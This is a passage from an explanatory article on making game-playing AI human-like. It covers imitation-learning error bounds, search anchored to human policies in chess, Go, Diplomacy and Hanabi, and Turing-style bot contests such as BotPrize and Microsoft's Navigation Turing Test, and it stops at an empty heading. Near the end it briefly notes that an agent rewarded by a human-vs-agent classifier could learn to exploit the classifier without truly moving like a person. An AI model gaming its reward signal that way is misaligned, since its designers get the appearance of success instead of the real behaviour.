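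A likely reason is that strong players choose many moves by calculating specific continuations. Suppose a bishop sacrifice wins in one position but loses if a pawn is one square further forward. A strong player can calculate the difference, while a clone without search has to recognise it from patterns in earlier games. If the network represents the two positions similarly, it may give the sacrifice the same probability in both. One wrong sacrifice can lose the game, even though such positions may be too rare to reduce move-matching accuracy much.

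The shortfall disappeared in bullet chess, where players have very little time to plan. Jacob and colleagues note that people rely more on intuition in these games, which fits the explanation. But a program that moves almost instantly also has an advantage on the clock, so the exception is not clear evidence about calculation.

A newer network with far more training data shows a similar pattern. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) trained a 210-million-parameter network on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. Playing its most likely move without search, the network reached 1837 on Stockfish's rating scale. Further training on games between players rated at least 2200 raised its rating by only 53 points, to 1890, although the minimum player rating had risen by 400. Lichess and Stockfish use different scales, so these ratings don't show how the network compares with the players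 it copied. The small gain still suggests that training on better players does not improve a clone to the same degree.

Networks without search can still play very well if they learn from something other than human moves. Badanin cites one with 270 million parameters that learned from Stockfish's evaluations of possible moves and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895. Part of the problem is therefore that a record of a human game contains the moves each player chose, but not the alternatives they rejected or the calculations behind their choices. Jacob and colleagues address this by adding search to the policy trained on human games when it plays.

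### How small errors compound

An imitator is also at a disadvantage because it learns from situations that people reached but plays in situations that its own actions helped produce. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. After one unusual error, the imitator may enter a situation that is rare in its training data, make another error there, and move still further from familiar play.

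Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the resulting damage. Let H be the number of decisions in a game, and let each decision cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the clone departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert reaches. If J is the total expected cost, then

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + H²ε.

The proof considers the first time the clone departs from the expert's choices. Until then, the clone meets the same situations as the expert and incurs the same penalties. The chance that it departs at some point is at most Hε. In the worst case it never recovers and incurs a penalty of 1 for each remaining decision, which adds at most H. The expected extra penalty is therefore at most Hε × H, or H²ε.

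*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more exact sum for the case where one error ruins the rest of the game. If a clone has error rate ε in a game of H decisions, its first error comes at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils H − t + 1 decisions. Multiplying these two quantities and adding the results over all t gives the following expected numbers of spoiled decisions for a clone with a 1% error rate.

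| Decisions in the game | Each error costs one decision | No recovery after an error | Upper limit, H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 25.3 | 64 |

Doubling the game's length doubles the total penalty if errors are isolated, but multiplies it by 3.5 if the clone never recovers from an error. At lower error rates, this second factor approaches four. The penalty cannot keep growing this way, because its total over H decisions cannot exceed H.

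The theorem assumes an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation. For experts who vary, Rajaraman and colleagues measure ε as the share of probability that would have to move from one action to another to make the clone's policy match theirs. If people divide 50%, 30% and 20% among three moves and a clone divides 45%, 30% and 25%, ε at that position is 5%. A chess model that matches 57% of human moves therefore shouldn't be assigned an ε of 43%, because many of the mismatches come from people's own variation.

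How much harm compounding errors do depends on whether the player can recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if an expert could take over after any error and limit the total extra loss to u, the clone's extra loss over H decisions is at most uHε, where ε is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself. With u = 3, a 1% error rate and 40 decisions, the limit is 1.2.

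Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to lower that error rate. The clone plays, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches, and the programmer adds these examples to the training data and retrains the clone. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. It is harder to use for human-like chess, because many people at each rating would have to choose moves in the positions the clone reaches.

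Asking an expert doesn't help in every game, either. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, for any learning method, there is some game in which the learner's average score falls short of the expert's by at least an amount proportional to |S|H²/N, even if the learner can question the expert during play. Here |S| is the number of possible situations, H is the number of moves in a game, and N is the number of recorded games. If the learner knows in advance how every action changes the situation, and the expert always makes the same move in the same situation, another method limits the shortfall's growth to at most H^1.5 instead of H².

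These worst cases are a poor guide to how much a chess clone actually loses. Chess has so many positions that |S|H²/N is far larger than any possible loss, and the theory treats situations as unrelated, while a neural network can apply what it learned in one position to similar ones. Games between weak players also contain more positions that follow blunders than masters' games do, so a clone of weak players has more examples of how to continue from them. Compounding error may therefore be part of why clones of strong players play worse than the players they copy, but the ratings of Maia and the Go programs do not show how much of the gap is due to compounding error and how much to missing calculation.

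The danger can be greater in games with continuous actions, such as steering a car or aiming a weapon, where an action can be wrong by any small amount. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some control problems the gap between the clone's performance and the expert's grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the clone's error is small in the situations the expert encountered. Longer demonstrations do not remove the problem in those cases.

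## Adding search while keeping play human

Search can supply the calculation that clones of strong players lack, but ordinary search also avoids the mistakes people make, so it lowered Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves. To get both strength and human-likeness, a search should change the clone's choice only when the gain is large enough. Jacob and colleagues built such searches for chess, Go, Diplomacy and Hanabi by penalising the agent for departing from human play.

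### A penalty for departing from human play

The clone serves as an anchor policy, written τ. Let Q(a) be the estimated value of action a, and π(a) the probability with which the agent takes it. The agent chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × D(π‖τ),

where Σ adds over the available actions. The first term is the agent's expected value, and λ sets the price of departing from the anchor. D is the KL divergence:

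D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) × log[π(a)/τ(a)].

The divergence between the agent's policy and the clone's is zero when the two are identical and grows as the agent favours actions to which the clone assigns low probability. If the agent always took an action to which the clone assigns a probability of 0.1, the divergence would be log(10), or about 2.3.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This means that Q(a) − λ × log[π(a)/τ(a)] must be equal for all actions, and rearranging gives the solution:

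π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

The agent starts from the human probability of each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value. In an invented position with three actions, the least popular one is the best:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor probability τ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value Q | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Agent's probability, λ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
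| Agent's probability, λ = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

With λ = 1, the agent plays almost as people do. With λ = 0.1, it usually takes action C but still chooses A or B about 40% of the time. With that λ, the mixture in the table scores 0.52 on the objective, compared with 0.46 for copying the anchor exactly and 0.47 for always taking C.

The penalty is in the same units as the values, so the same λ keeps play closer to the clone in a game scored from 0 to 1 than in one scored from 0 to 25. If the clone gives an action zero probability, the search never plays it, however good it is.

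### How tree search applies the penalty

Monte Carlo tree search, the method used by AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess and other board games, applies a similar penalty without calculating it explicitly. Each simulated line starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a new position. A value network estimates who will win from there, and the program updates the average value Q of each move along the line. At each step, the program picks the move with the highest

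Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N/(1 + n(a)),

where N is the number of times it has tried any move in that position, n(a) is the number of times it has tried move a, and c is a constant chosen by the designer. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network considers likely but the search has seldom tried. Suppose c = 1, N = 49 and a move has a probability of 0.1. Its bonus is 0.7 if the program has never tried it and 0.07 if it has tried it nine times. When the search ends, the program's probability for each move is that move's share of the visits.

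Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that the share of visits AlphaZero's search gives each move approximately maximizes expected value minus a KL penalty for departing from the policy network. The strength of the penalty, λ, is roughly c/√N, where c is the exploration constant and N is the number of simulations, so a longer search weakens the penalty unless the designer also raises c. AlphaZero learned its policy network from self-play, so the penalty does not tie its search to human play, but the same penalty keeps a search close to human play when the network is trained to imitate people.

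The divergence in tree search runs in the opposite direction, from τ to π:

D(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) × log[τ(a)/π(a)].

This is the extra log loss the agent would have if it had to predict the clone's moves. It becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to any move the clone might play, so the search always leaves each of those moves some probability. The solution is also different. Each move a has probability λ × τ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

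When λ = 1, both directions give the three actions above probabilities of 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13. When λ = 0.1, the tree-search version gives 0.19, 0.14 and 0.67. With a very weak penalty of λ = 0.01, the tree-search version still takes action A about 2% of the time, while the exponential formula gives it a probability of less than one in a trillion. If a person then played A, it would greatly increase the log loss of the agent using the exponential formula.

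Jacob and colleagues used both versions of the penalty and found that its form mattered less than having some reasonable penalty. The form can matter more in training. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) used self-play to improve a chess network that plays without search, with the network's own prior policy as the anchor. Only the version penalised in the tree-search direction became better than the original network at finding checkmates of every length tested. The experiment measured playing strength and did not use a human anchor.

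### Chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues added searches of 50 simulated lines to three of the original Maia networks. The search used only Maia's move probabilities and its estimates of who would win, both learned from human games. For Go, they trained a similar network on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows move-matching accuracy at different values of c, from a strong anchor on the left to a weak one on the right.

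| Network and players | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, so the 1100 network's gain is barely detectable, while the 1900 network's gain of 1.1 points is clear. Search hurt Maia in the earlier study because that study used a standard engine's settings, which anchored the search too weakly.

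Search also made the clones much stronger. The 1900 network with search scored 72% at c = 10, 88% at c = 2 and 94% at c = 0.5 against the same network without search. A score of 88% corresponds to an Elo difference of about 350 points, although only between these two programs. Both sampled their moves at a temperature of one, which leaves the network without search prone to random blunders. At a temperature of 0.3, the network with search still scored 86% at c = 2, so removing unlikely moves accounts for little of the advantage.

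Log loss improved too, so the higher accuracy did not come at the expense of the rest of the distribution. For the 1900 network, log loss fell from 1.440 to 1.418 at c = 2, then rose to 1.529 at c = 0.5. Jacob and colleagues calculated these figures from the smooth solution that tree search approximates. They could not use the visit shares because those give unvisited moves zero probability.

Two further results suggest that the search captures some of people's own calculation. First, the improvement for players rated 1900–1999 grew from about 0.8 points in three-minute games to about 2 points in the slowest games, where people have more time to look ahead. The figures for slow games have standard errors of about half a point, but the trend also appears, more weakly, for players rated 1500–1599. Second, search helped each network most when predicting players stronger than those it had learned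 from. Adding search to a clone is therefore somewhat like replacing a weaker player with a stronger one.

Jacob and colleagues showed that search makes a clone much stronger and better at predicting human moves. They did not test these programs against people or show that search brings a clone up to the level of the players it copies.

### Simultaneous moves in Diplomacy

Ordinary tree search assumes that players take turns and can see the whole position. In Diplomacy, seven players write orders for their armies and fleets in secret and reveal them at the same time. The value of an order depends on what the other players have ordered, and every player is trying to anticipate the others. Jacob and colleagues used the version without messages, called no-press Diplomacy.

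Their algorithm, piKL-hedge, adds a human anchor to hedge, a standard method for finding stable policies in such games. On each turn, it works as follows:

1. The clone proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. The program draws one set for each player from that player's current policy.
3. For each player, it calculates how well every proposed set would have done against the orders drawn for the others. A value network trained on human games supplies the scores.
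4. It updates every player's policy and repeats the process, 512 times in these experiments. The final policy is the average over all the rounds.

After many rounds, the updated policy approaches the exponential formula, with Q(a) replaced by the action's average value so far. Suppose France's best plan works only if Germany leaves a border open. As France chooses the plan more often, Germany gains more by closing the border, and the plan becomes less valuable to France. Because every player has a human anchor, the program also models its opponents as staying fairly close to human habits.

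Jacob and colleagues proved that the average policy's divergence from the anchor is eventually at most D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward. This limit is loose. With rewards from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.1, it is 10, which would allow an agent to always choose an action that people choose once in 22,000 turns. Jacob and colleagues also proved that in two-player games with strictly opposed interests, the policies come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The remaining gap is proportional to λ. This equilibrium guarantee does not cover Diplomacy, whose seven players can benefit from cooperating.

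One agent played against six copies of the clone, so an agent of equal strength would score 14.3%. At λ = 0.1, piKL-hedge scored 21.1% and predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone did. At λ = 0.001, it scored 52.7% but predicted human orders less accurately. Without the anchor, hedge scored 46.5% and was about 6% less accurate than piKL-hedge at λ = 0.001. An agent will misjudge opponents who play like people if it expects them to play like an unanchored search.

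The advantage was smaller against a more varied field. In games among eight kinds of program, piKL-hedge with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% and an unanchored search averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. At λ = 0.1, the setting that preserved human-likeness, piKL-hedge scored 15.6% while the unanchored search scored 36.8%, so imitating people closely lowered its score when some opponents were strong programs. None of these games included people, so they don't show how well the agent would do in a human tournament.

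### Cooperation in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players see their partners' cards but not their own. They share a limited supply of hints and must play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. After three wrong plays, the team loses all its points. Jacob and colleagues trained a clone on about 236,000 two-player games and then added search. For each possible action, the program repeatedly samples a hand it might be holding, plays out the rest of the game using the clone's moves for both players, and averages the results. It then applies the exponential formula.

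| Agent | Accuracy in predicting people | Average score with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Clone without search | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| Search, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| Search, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| Search without an anchor | 25.3% | 20.2 |

At λ = 10, the search predicted people's actions as well as the clone did and raised the average score to 15.2, close to the average of 15.9 in the human games. The clone had scored so badly mainly because it sampled its actions, and a few unlikely actions can make the team lose every point. When the clone always took its most likely action, it averaged 19.7, and adding the search at λ = 10 raised this only to 22.0. A lower sampling temperature could therefore have produced much of the search's improvement.

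The unanchored search predicted people far worse and scored lower than the search with λ = 0.5. Each player's search assumes that its partner will act like the clone. If both search without an anchor, that assumption is wrong, and they misinterpret each other's actions. The anchor keeps their play human enough for the assumption to stay roughly right, while still letting them avoid serious blunders. But these scores come from agents paired with copies of themselves, and human partners may react differently.

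### Allie and human thinking time

People calculate longer on some moves than on others, so Zhang and colleagues made the length of Allie's search proportional to the time it predicts a person would think. If the program ran ten simulated lines per second of predicted thought, for example, it would run 20 when it predicted two seconds and 150 when it predicted 15. In the experiment, it averaged 50 lines per move. Allie adjusts c with the length of each search to keep the anchor's strength constant.

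Zhang and colleagues then ran the largest test of these methods against people, with 2,412 players and 7,483 blitz games on Lichess. The programs were meant to match each opponent's level, except for one deliberately strong version. The researchers divided the opponents into 200-point rating groups, estimated how strongly each program performed against each group, and compared that with the group's average rating.

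| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against players rated 1100 | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, no search, likeliest move at a 2500 setting | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 lines on every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, search scaled to thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

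An Elo difference of 49 points gives the stronger side an expected score of about 57%, so the best version was usually a fairly even opponent. The gap counts playing too strongly the same as playing too weakly. Most of the improvement came against the strongest players, where Allie without search performed more than 350 points below its opponents. Setting it to a rating of 2500 and having it always play its most likely move recovered only about a third of that shortfall. Against players rated 1100, Allie was better matched without search.

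Scaling the search to thinking time also seems to help, since the fixed search with the same total computation performed 210 points worse against players rated 2500. The difference between average gaps of 80 and 49 is less certain, because if the games were divided evenly, each program would have played only about 190 games against each rating group, giving its estimated rating a standard error of about 25 points.

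Adding search barely changed how human-like Allie's play was. Both kinds of search raised move-matching accuracy from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the search scaled to thinking time improved predictions only for players rated about 2300 or higher. The Allie results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the Maia experiments do, namely that search made Allie much stronger against experts without making it worse at predicting human moves.

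After the games, players rated the programs in a survey. About 29% strongly agreed that Allie was human-like, compared with 25% for Maia, and 39% strongly agreed that Allie was enjoyable to play, compared with 28% for Maia. All the players knew they were playing a bot, which may have affected their answers. Some complained that Allie blundered late in the game or paused when only one move made sense. Yet Allie's accuracy at matching human moves was highest near the end of the game, where many moves are obvious and an occasional blunder hardly lowers the average.

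### Learning when people follow the engine

In Allie and the programs of Jacob and colleagues, the designer decides how strongly to anchor the search. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, instead trained a small network to learn from human games when to trust an engine. Maia-3 first proposes 16 moves, which include the one the person played in more than 99% of cases. Stockfish evaluates each of them. The small network sees Maia-3's probabilities and Stockfish's evaluations together, and gives each move an adjustment δ(a). The new probability is proportional to

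τ(a) × exp(δ(a)),

where τ is Maia-3's policy. This is the same form as the earlier solution, with a learned adjustment in place of Q(a)/λ. All the adjustments start at zero, so Matilda begins as an exact copy of Maia-3, and training changes them only to lower the log loss on human moves.

In blitz games by players rated above 3000, Matilda raised move-matching accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% and cut log loss by 18.5%. Log loss fell by 11.6% for players rated 2900–3000 and by about 4% for those rated 2800–2900. These results exclude known engine and cheater accounts and do not use the optional adjustment for individual style. The top group had only 105 players, but predictions improved for 91% of them.

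For players rated between 2500 and 2800, log loss fell by only about half a percent. Carlson interprets the pattern as evidence that calculation matters mainly at the very top. However, Matilda had no Stockfish evaluations for the blitz positions in this range, which made up nearly all of the test, so the small gain there came from the rest of Matilda and doesn't measure what search would add. In the slower games of players rated 2700–2800, where Matilda had the evaluations, log loss fell by 6.8%. Some of that may come from adapting to slower play, because Maia-3 learned only from blitz. Jacob and colleagues had also found that search helped predict the moves of players rated as low as 1500.

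A controlled comparison gives better evidence that the engine caused the gains above 2800. Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions on identical data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced log loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900, by 5.1% for those rated 2900–3000 and by 9.6% above 3000. The version without them was only about half a percent better than Maia-3. When Leela replaced Stockfish, the reductions were almost the same up to 3000 but smaller above that, at 6.6%.

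Stockfish's evaluations improved predictions substantially in the half or so of positions where these players chose its top move, but made predictions about 4% worse in the rest. Log loss fell by 41% where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a clear mistake and the person played Stockfish's top move instead. Any model that shifts probability towards the engine's choice will predict better when people play that move and worse when they don't, so the 41% is not by itself evidence that these players calculated their moves. Predictions improved overall because the players chose the engine's move often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses.

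Another possible explanation is that modern experts have memorised engine moves. Carlson tested this in Go, using a network from KataGo's *Extra Networks* that predicts the moves of people of different ranks and periods. Search evidence reduced log loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014–15, before strong Go programs influenced play, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. These results are statistically indistinguishable, so memorised engine moves are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

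The same experiment found no measurable gain for strong amateurs, possibly because it used a weaker search for their games than for the professionals'. For the amateurs, one search shared 100 simulated lines among all the candidate moves and left about two thirds of those moves unexamined, whereas for the professionals each candidate had its own search of 150 lines.

### Where strength and human-likeness diverge

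The same correction can make an agent more or less human-like, depending on whether people also make it. In the invented pawn position, 50% of players advance the pawn and 30% make the correct capture. Suppose the capture is worth 0.2 more than the advance, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is 1. Under the exponential formula, the capture becomes the agent's most likely move once λ falls below about 0.39. The agent then plays better, but its most likely move matches these players' choices only 30% of the time, down from 50%.

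In a stronger group, 50% of players might calculate that the capture is correct, while 30% advance the pawn. A clone that has missed the tactical detail might still give the advance a probability of 0.5 and the capture 0.3. The same search then raises accuracy from 30% to 50% by switching the prediction to the capture. This is why search made almost no difference to predictions of players rated 1100 but improved predictions of those rated 1900, and why the best anchor was weaker for the stronger players. The approximation λ = c/√N puts peak accuracy at a λ of about 0.7 for the 1100 network and 0.3 for the 1900 network.

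Beyond those peaks, playing strength kept rising while accuracy fell. Lowering c from 2 to 0.5 raised the 1900 network's win rate against the raw clone from 88% to 94% but reduced its accuracy by almost two points, to below the clone's. The search had begun to correct mistakes that players at this level make. In Diplomacy and Hanabi, search with a strong anchor improved play without measurably reducing accuracy, but it did not clearly make the agents better predictors. Weakening the anchor made them stronger but less human-like. Removing it entirely could make them both weaker and less human-like, because an agent in those games also needs to know what the other players will do.

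## Tests in which judges try to tell bots from players

In chess and Go, researchers can compare an agent's move with the one a person chose in the same position. This is harder in a first-person shooter because players move and aim continuously in a three-dimensional world, so almost no situation occurs twice. Hingston (2009), in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, proposed using judges instead. The idea comes from Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Hingston's version, the judge plays a video game with a person and a bot, and the bot passes if the judge cannot tell from how it plays that it is a bot. The test measures only the ability to appear human, and Hingston does not claim that a bot that passes is intelligent. Appearing human matters to game companies because players seem to enjoy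 human-like opponents more.

### The first BotPrize contests

Hingston turned the test into a contest called BotPrize, played in the shooter Unreal Tournament 2004. Players score a point for each opponent they kill, and those who die return to the game after a few seconds. The 2008 final had five judges, five bots and five students who were reasonably good at the game. Each judge played five ten-minute matches, always against one student and one bot. The students played to win, for a small cash prize.

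Hingston removed clues unrelated to play by making all characters look the same, giving them random names and disabling chat. Weapons did a fifth of their normal damage, so judges had longer to watch each opponent. After each match, the judge rated both opponents on a five-step scale from "not very humanlike bot" to "human", and could give the top rating to both or neither. To pass, a bot needed the top rating from four of the five judges.

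No bot passed. On a scale of 0 to 4, the students averaged between 2.8 and 4.0 and the bots between 0.4 and 2.4, so every student seemed more human than every bot. But two of the five students also failed, each getting the top rating from only two judges, as the winning bot did. The 2009 contest ended similarly, with every bot deceiving one judge and every person averaging higher than every bot.

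The judges' comments show which clues they used. Players who got stuck on walls, jumped up and down on the spot or failed to dodge always turned out to be bots. Aggression, good tactics and adapting to the opponent almost always indicated a person. Skill misled the judges about both people and bots. One judge wrote that a student "seemed too fast and perfect", while several designers made their bots more convincing by having them miss shots or react late. Predictability was also a poor guide, although players commonly consider it typical of bots. Hingston warns that the contest produced too few ratings for a rigorous statistical analysis.

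### Voting with a gun

Separate rooms, fixed rounds and rating forms made the contest laborious to run, so Hingston (2010), in *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots*, made judging part of the game. Every player, human or bot, received a gun with two firing modes, one for opponents they thought were bots and one for those they thought were people. A correct shot killed the target and earned the shooter ten points, while a wrong one killed the shooter and deducted ten points. Each player could judge each opponent only once, and the two modes looked and sounded the same to other players.

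A player's humanness score was the percentage of these votes that were for "human". A bot needed 50% to win the main prize. *UT^2* (Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, 2011) lists the scores from 2010, the first year of the new format. The seven people scored between 35% and 80%, with an average of 50%, and five of them scored below the threshold for bots. The five bots scored between 9% and 32%.

Attaching points to the votes affects what the scores mean. Suppose a player cannot tell people from bots at all but knows that 60% of the opponents are bots. Voting "bot" every time earns an average of

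0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points per vote,

while voting "human" every time loses two points per vote. If everyone followed this reasoning, every person in the match would get a humanness score of zero. The score therefore depends on how many bots the players expect to meet, as well as on how each opponent behaves.

The new format also changed how people played. In 2008, the students had ignored the judging and tried to win. From 2010, all the people in a match were judges. Schrum and colleagues noticed that these judges often stood back to watch other players, which makes little sense in an ordinary match but which bots now had to imitate to seem human.

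### The two bots that passed

Two bots scored above 50% for humanness in the 2012 BotPrize contest. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen report 52.2% for MirrorBot and 51.9% for their own bot, UT^2, in *BotPrize 2012 Champion*. The other four bots scored between 16.0% and 36.0%. The human players averaged 40%, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012).

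UT^2 had 11 modules, ranked by priority. Several times a second, the program went down the list and gave control of the bot to the first module that applied. The module for getting unstuck came first because being stuck is an obvious sign of a bot. Others handled tasks such as collecting weapons, fighting and chasing.

UT^2 replayed recordings of people for much of its movement. Its designers had people run through each level without opponents and recorded their positions over time. When the bot was stuck or had nothing more urgent to do, it followed a nearby recorded path. Schrum and colleagues found that the bot spent less time stuck when it used these recordings. The method works only on levels that have been recorded, which is a limitation because users can create their own levels.

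The designers evolved UT^2's fighting behaviour instead of copying it from people. Over many generations, they selected neural networks that did more damage, took less and bumped into fewer walls. They then restricted the result to keep it from looking superhuman. The bot always faced the opponent it was fighting and could not back into a wall. Its aim became less accurate with distance and when it or its target was moving. Another module made it stand and watch opponents it had not yet judged, as human players did.

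*The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots* (Polceanu, Mora and colleagues, 2016) describes how MirrorBot copied the people it met. Most of the time, the bot followed hand-written rules for moving, aiming and shooting. When it met an opponent who was not attacking it, it began recording that player's movements, aim, jumps, crouches, shots and choice of weapon. It then played these back as a mirror image, after a delay close to human reaction time. A player who stopped fighting to inspect MirrorBot therefore saw a version of their own behaviour. In *MirrorBot* (2013), Mihai Polceanu, MirrorBot's programmer, argues that the mirroring made the bot seem more human. The contest score alone cannot confirm this, because it covers the whole bot and the mirroring was active for only part of the time.

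MirrorBot received only 23 votes and UT^2 only 27, so their scores correspond to 12 and 14 votes for "human". One fewer "human" vote would have left each bot at about 48%. The 95% confidence interval for each runs from roughly 33% to 70%, which includes the human average of 40%. The result is good evidence that people often mistook these bots for players, but only weakly supports the claim that the bots seemed more human than the average person.

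### When people fail the test

A score of 50% shows that judges cannot tell a bot from a person only if they also call real people human half the time. If judges could not tell the difference at all and called 40% of all players human, people and bots would both score 40%, and a perfect imitator would fail a test with a 50% threshold. If they called 70% of all players human, even a somewhat suspicious bot would pass.

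This baseline varied widely in the 2014 contest, where the organisers for the first time collected verdicts from both players in the match and spectators. Real people received an average humanness score of 16.6% from players and 68.0% from spectators, compared with 12.8% and 63.6% for bots. The final score was the average of the two, and no human or bot reached 50%. MirrorBot came second overall with 46.7%, behind one person with 49.7% and ahead of the other three people.

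The table compares average scores across the contests with those from an earlier test by Laird and Duchi, which Hingston describes. In that test, judges watched videos of people and bots playing the shooter Quake.

| Test | Judges | People called human | Bots called human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quake videos | Spectators | 89% | 44% | 45 points |
| BotPrize 2010 | Players | 50% | 22% | 28 points |
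| BotPrize 2012 | Players | 40% | 34% | 6 points |
| BotPrize 2014 | Players | 17% | 13% | 4 points |
| BotPrize 2014 | Spectators | 68% | 64% | 4 points |

In 2014, the choice of judge changed the scores by about 51 points, compared with about four for whether the judge was rating a person or a bot. The contest does not show why players were so much more suspicious than other judges. Players could test an opponent by interacting with it, but they also had to defend themselves while judging.

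Polceanu and colleagues conclude that a bot's score should be compared with people's scores under the same conditions, not with a fixed threshold. Polceanu programmed MirrorBot and so had a stake in the question, but the argument is sound. The difference between the two scores is more informative than either score alone, and both have to come from the same matches because conditions can make people look artificial. On a low-gravity level in 2014, players spent so much time gliding through the air that even the real people seemed like bots.

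### Microsoft's Navigation Turing Test

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) studied a simpler task, running to a marked location in a commercial video game. Players could not fight or jump, so the judges could assess only how the character moved.

The researchers trained two agents by reinforcement learning, without using human play. Both agents earned reward for approaching and reaching the target, and lost a little with every step. The "symbolic" agent received numbers such as its own position and the direction and distance of the target. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing the distances to surrounding objects. The researchers expected this to make its movement more human-like because the image was closer to what people see. Both agents reached the target reliably.

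Sixty Microsoft employees then watched pairs of videos side by side and chose the video in each pair that seemed more likely to show a human player. The researchers matched the videos in each pair by target location. They also cut the last one to three seconds from the human videos, because people had to stop moving to end the recording, which would have revealed that they were human.

Each judge saw six pairs that matched a person with an agent and four that matched the two agents with each other. Thirty judges compared people with the hybrid agent and picked the person 84% of the time. The other 30 compared people with the symbolic agent and picked the person 77% of the time. The agents reached the target reliably, but that was not enough to make them look human.

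Both groups of judges thought the hybrid agent looked more human than the symbolic one, by 78% to 22% in the first group and 62% to 38% in the second. Yet the hybrid agent was easier to tell from a real person, so the results do not place the two agents on a single scale of human-likeness. Devlin and colleagues suggest that judgments may depend on what else the judges have seen. Chance could also explain the discrepancy, since all the judges in a group saw the same six human–agent pairs, and one or two odd videos could have affected the result.

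Collecting human verdicts for every new version of an agent is slow and expensive, so the researchers also trained six neural networks to tell recordings of people from recordings of agents. Some networks received video, some the character's position over time, and others a compressed image of the video or the path. On recordings from new players, the networks were right between 58% and 85% of the time. The two best used only the character's position, although the human judges had watched video. The networks that received video had probably learned details specific to their training recordings.

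When a pair showed a person and an agent, most human judges had correctly identified the person, so the best automated judges usually agreed with them. But when both videos showed agents, all six networks had low accuracy in predicting which one people found more human, and some tended to rank the videos in the opposite order to people. This is partly because the networks were trained only to tell people from agents, using data that did not indicate whether one agent looked more human than another.

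This limits the use of automated judges in development, where a designer needs to know whether a new version is slightly more human-like than the last. Devlin and colleagues also advise against directly rewarding an agent when such a network classifies it as human. The agent could learn to exploit the network's weaknesses without moving more like a person.

### How the design of a test changes the verdict

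Judges who play in a match can test whether their opponents adapt. In 2008, one BotPrize judge found a way to use the level's layout to escape opponents. The bots kept falling for it, but the people worked out what the judge was doing and countered it. In 2009, Hingston added a weapon that froze its target to the floor for 30 seconds. People quickly learned to freeze an opponent and then switch to an ordinary weapon to kill them. Judges who watch a recording see such adaptation only if someone in the match happened to provoke it.

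Longer tests give a bot more chances to make a revealing mistake. Suppose a bot gets stuck in a corner at random, on average once every ten minutes. A judge has about a 10% chance of seeing this in one minute and about a 63% chance in ten minutes. The videos in the Navigation Turing Test were short, since people needed an average of 26 seconds to reach the target. Agents that pass in clips of that length might not pass in a full match.

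What judges know about the game affects the standard they apply. The only 2008 judge who was not a keen player beat one of the bots and concluded, correctly, that it was not human because "any human should beat me." The same judge thought that two of the students seemed robotic. Another judge, an expert player, used a special move to become invisible and took a human opponent for a bot because the opponent could still follow. The contest's modified software had probably kept displaying the judge's name on the opponent's screen, showing where the judge was.

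The form of the question also affects the result. Judges in BotPrize could call everyone a bot, but those in the Navigation Turing Test had to choose one of two videos. Judges who could not tell the difference would pick the person about half the time, however suspicious they were, so a forced choice removes the problem of the moving baseline. But it does not show whether the judges found either candidate convincing, and the result depends on the particular people the agent is compared with.

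### The same model with and without a persona

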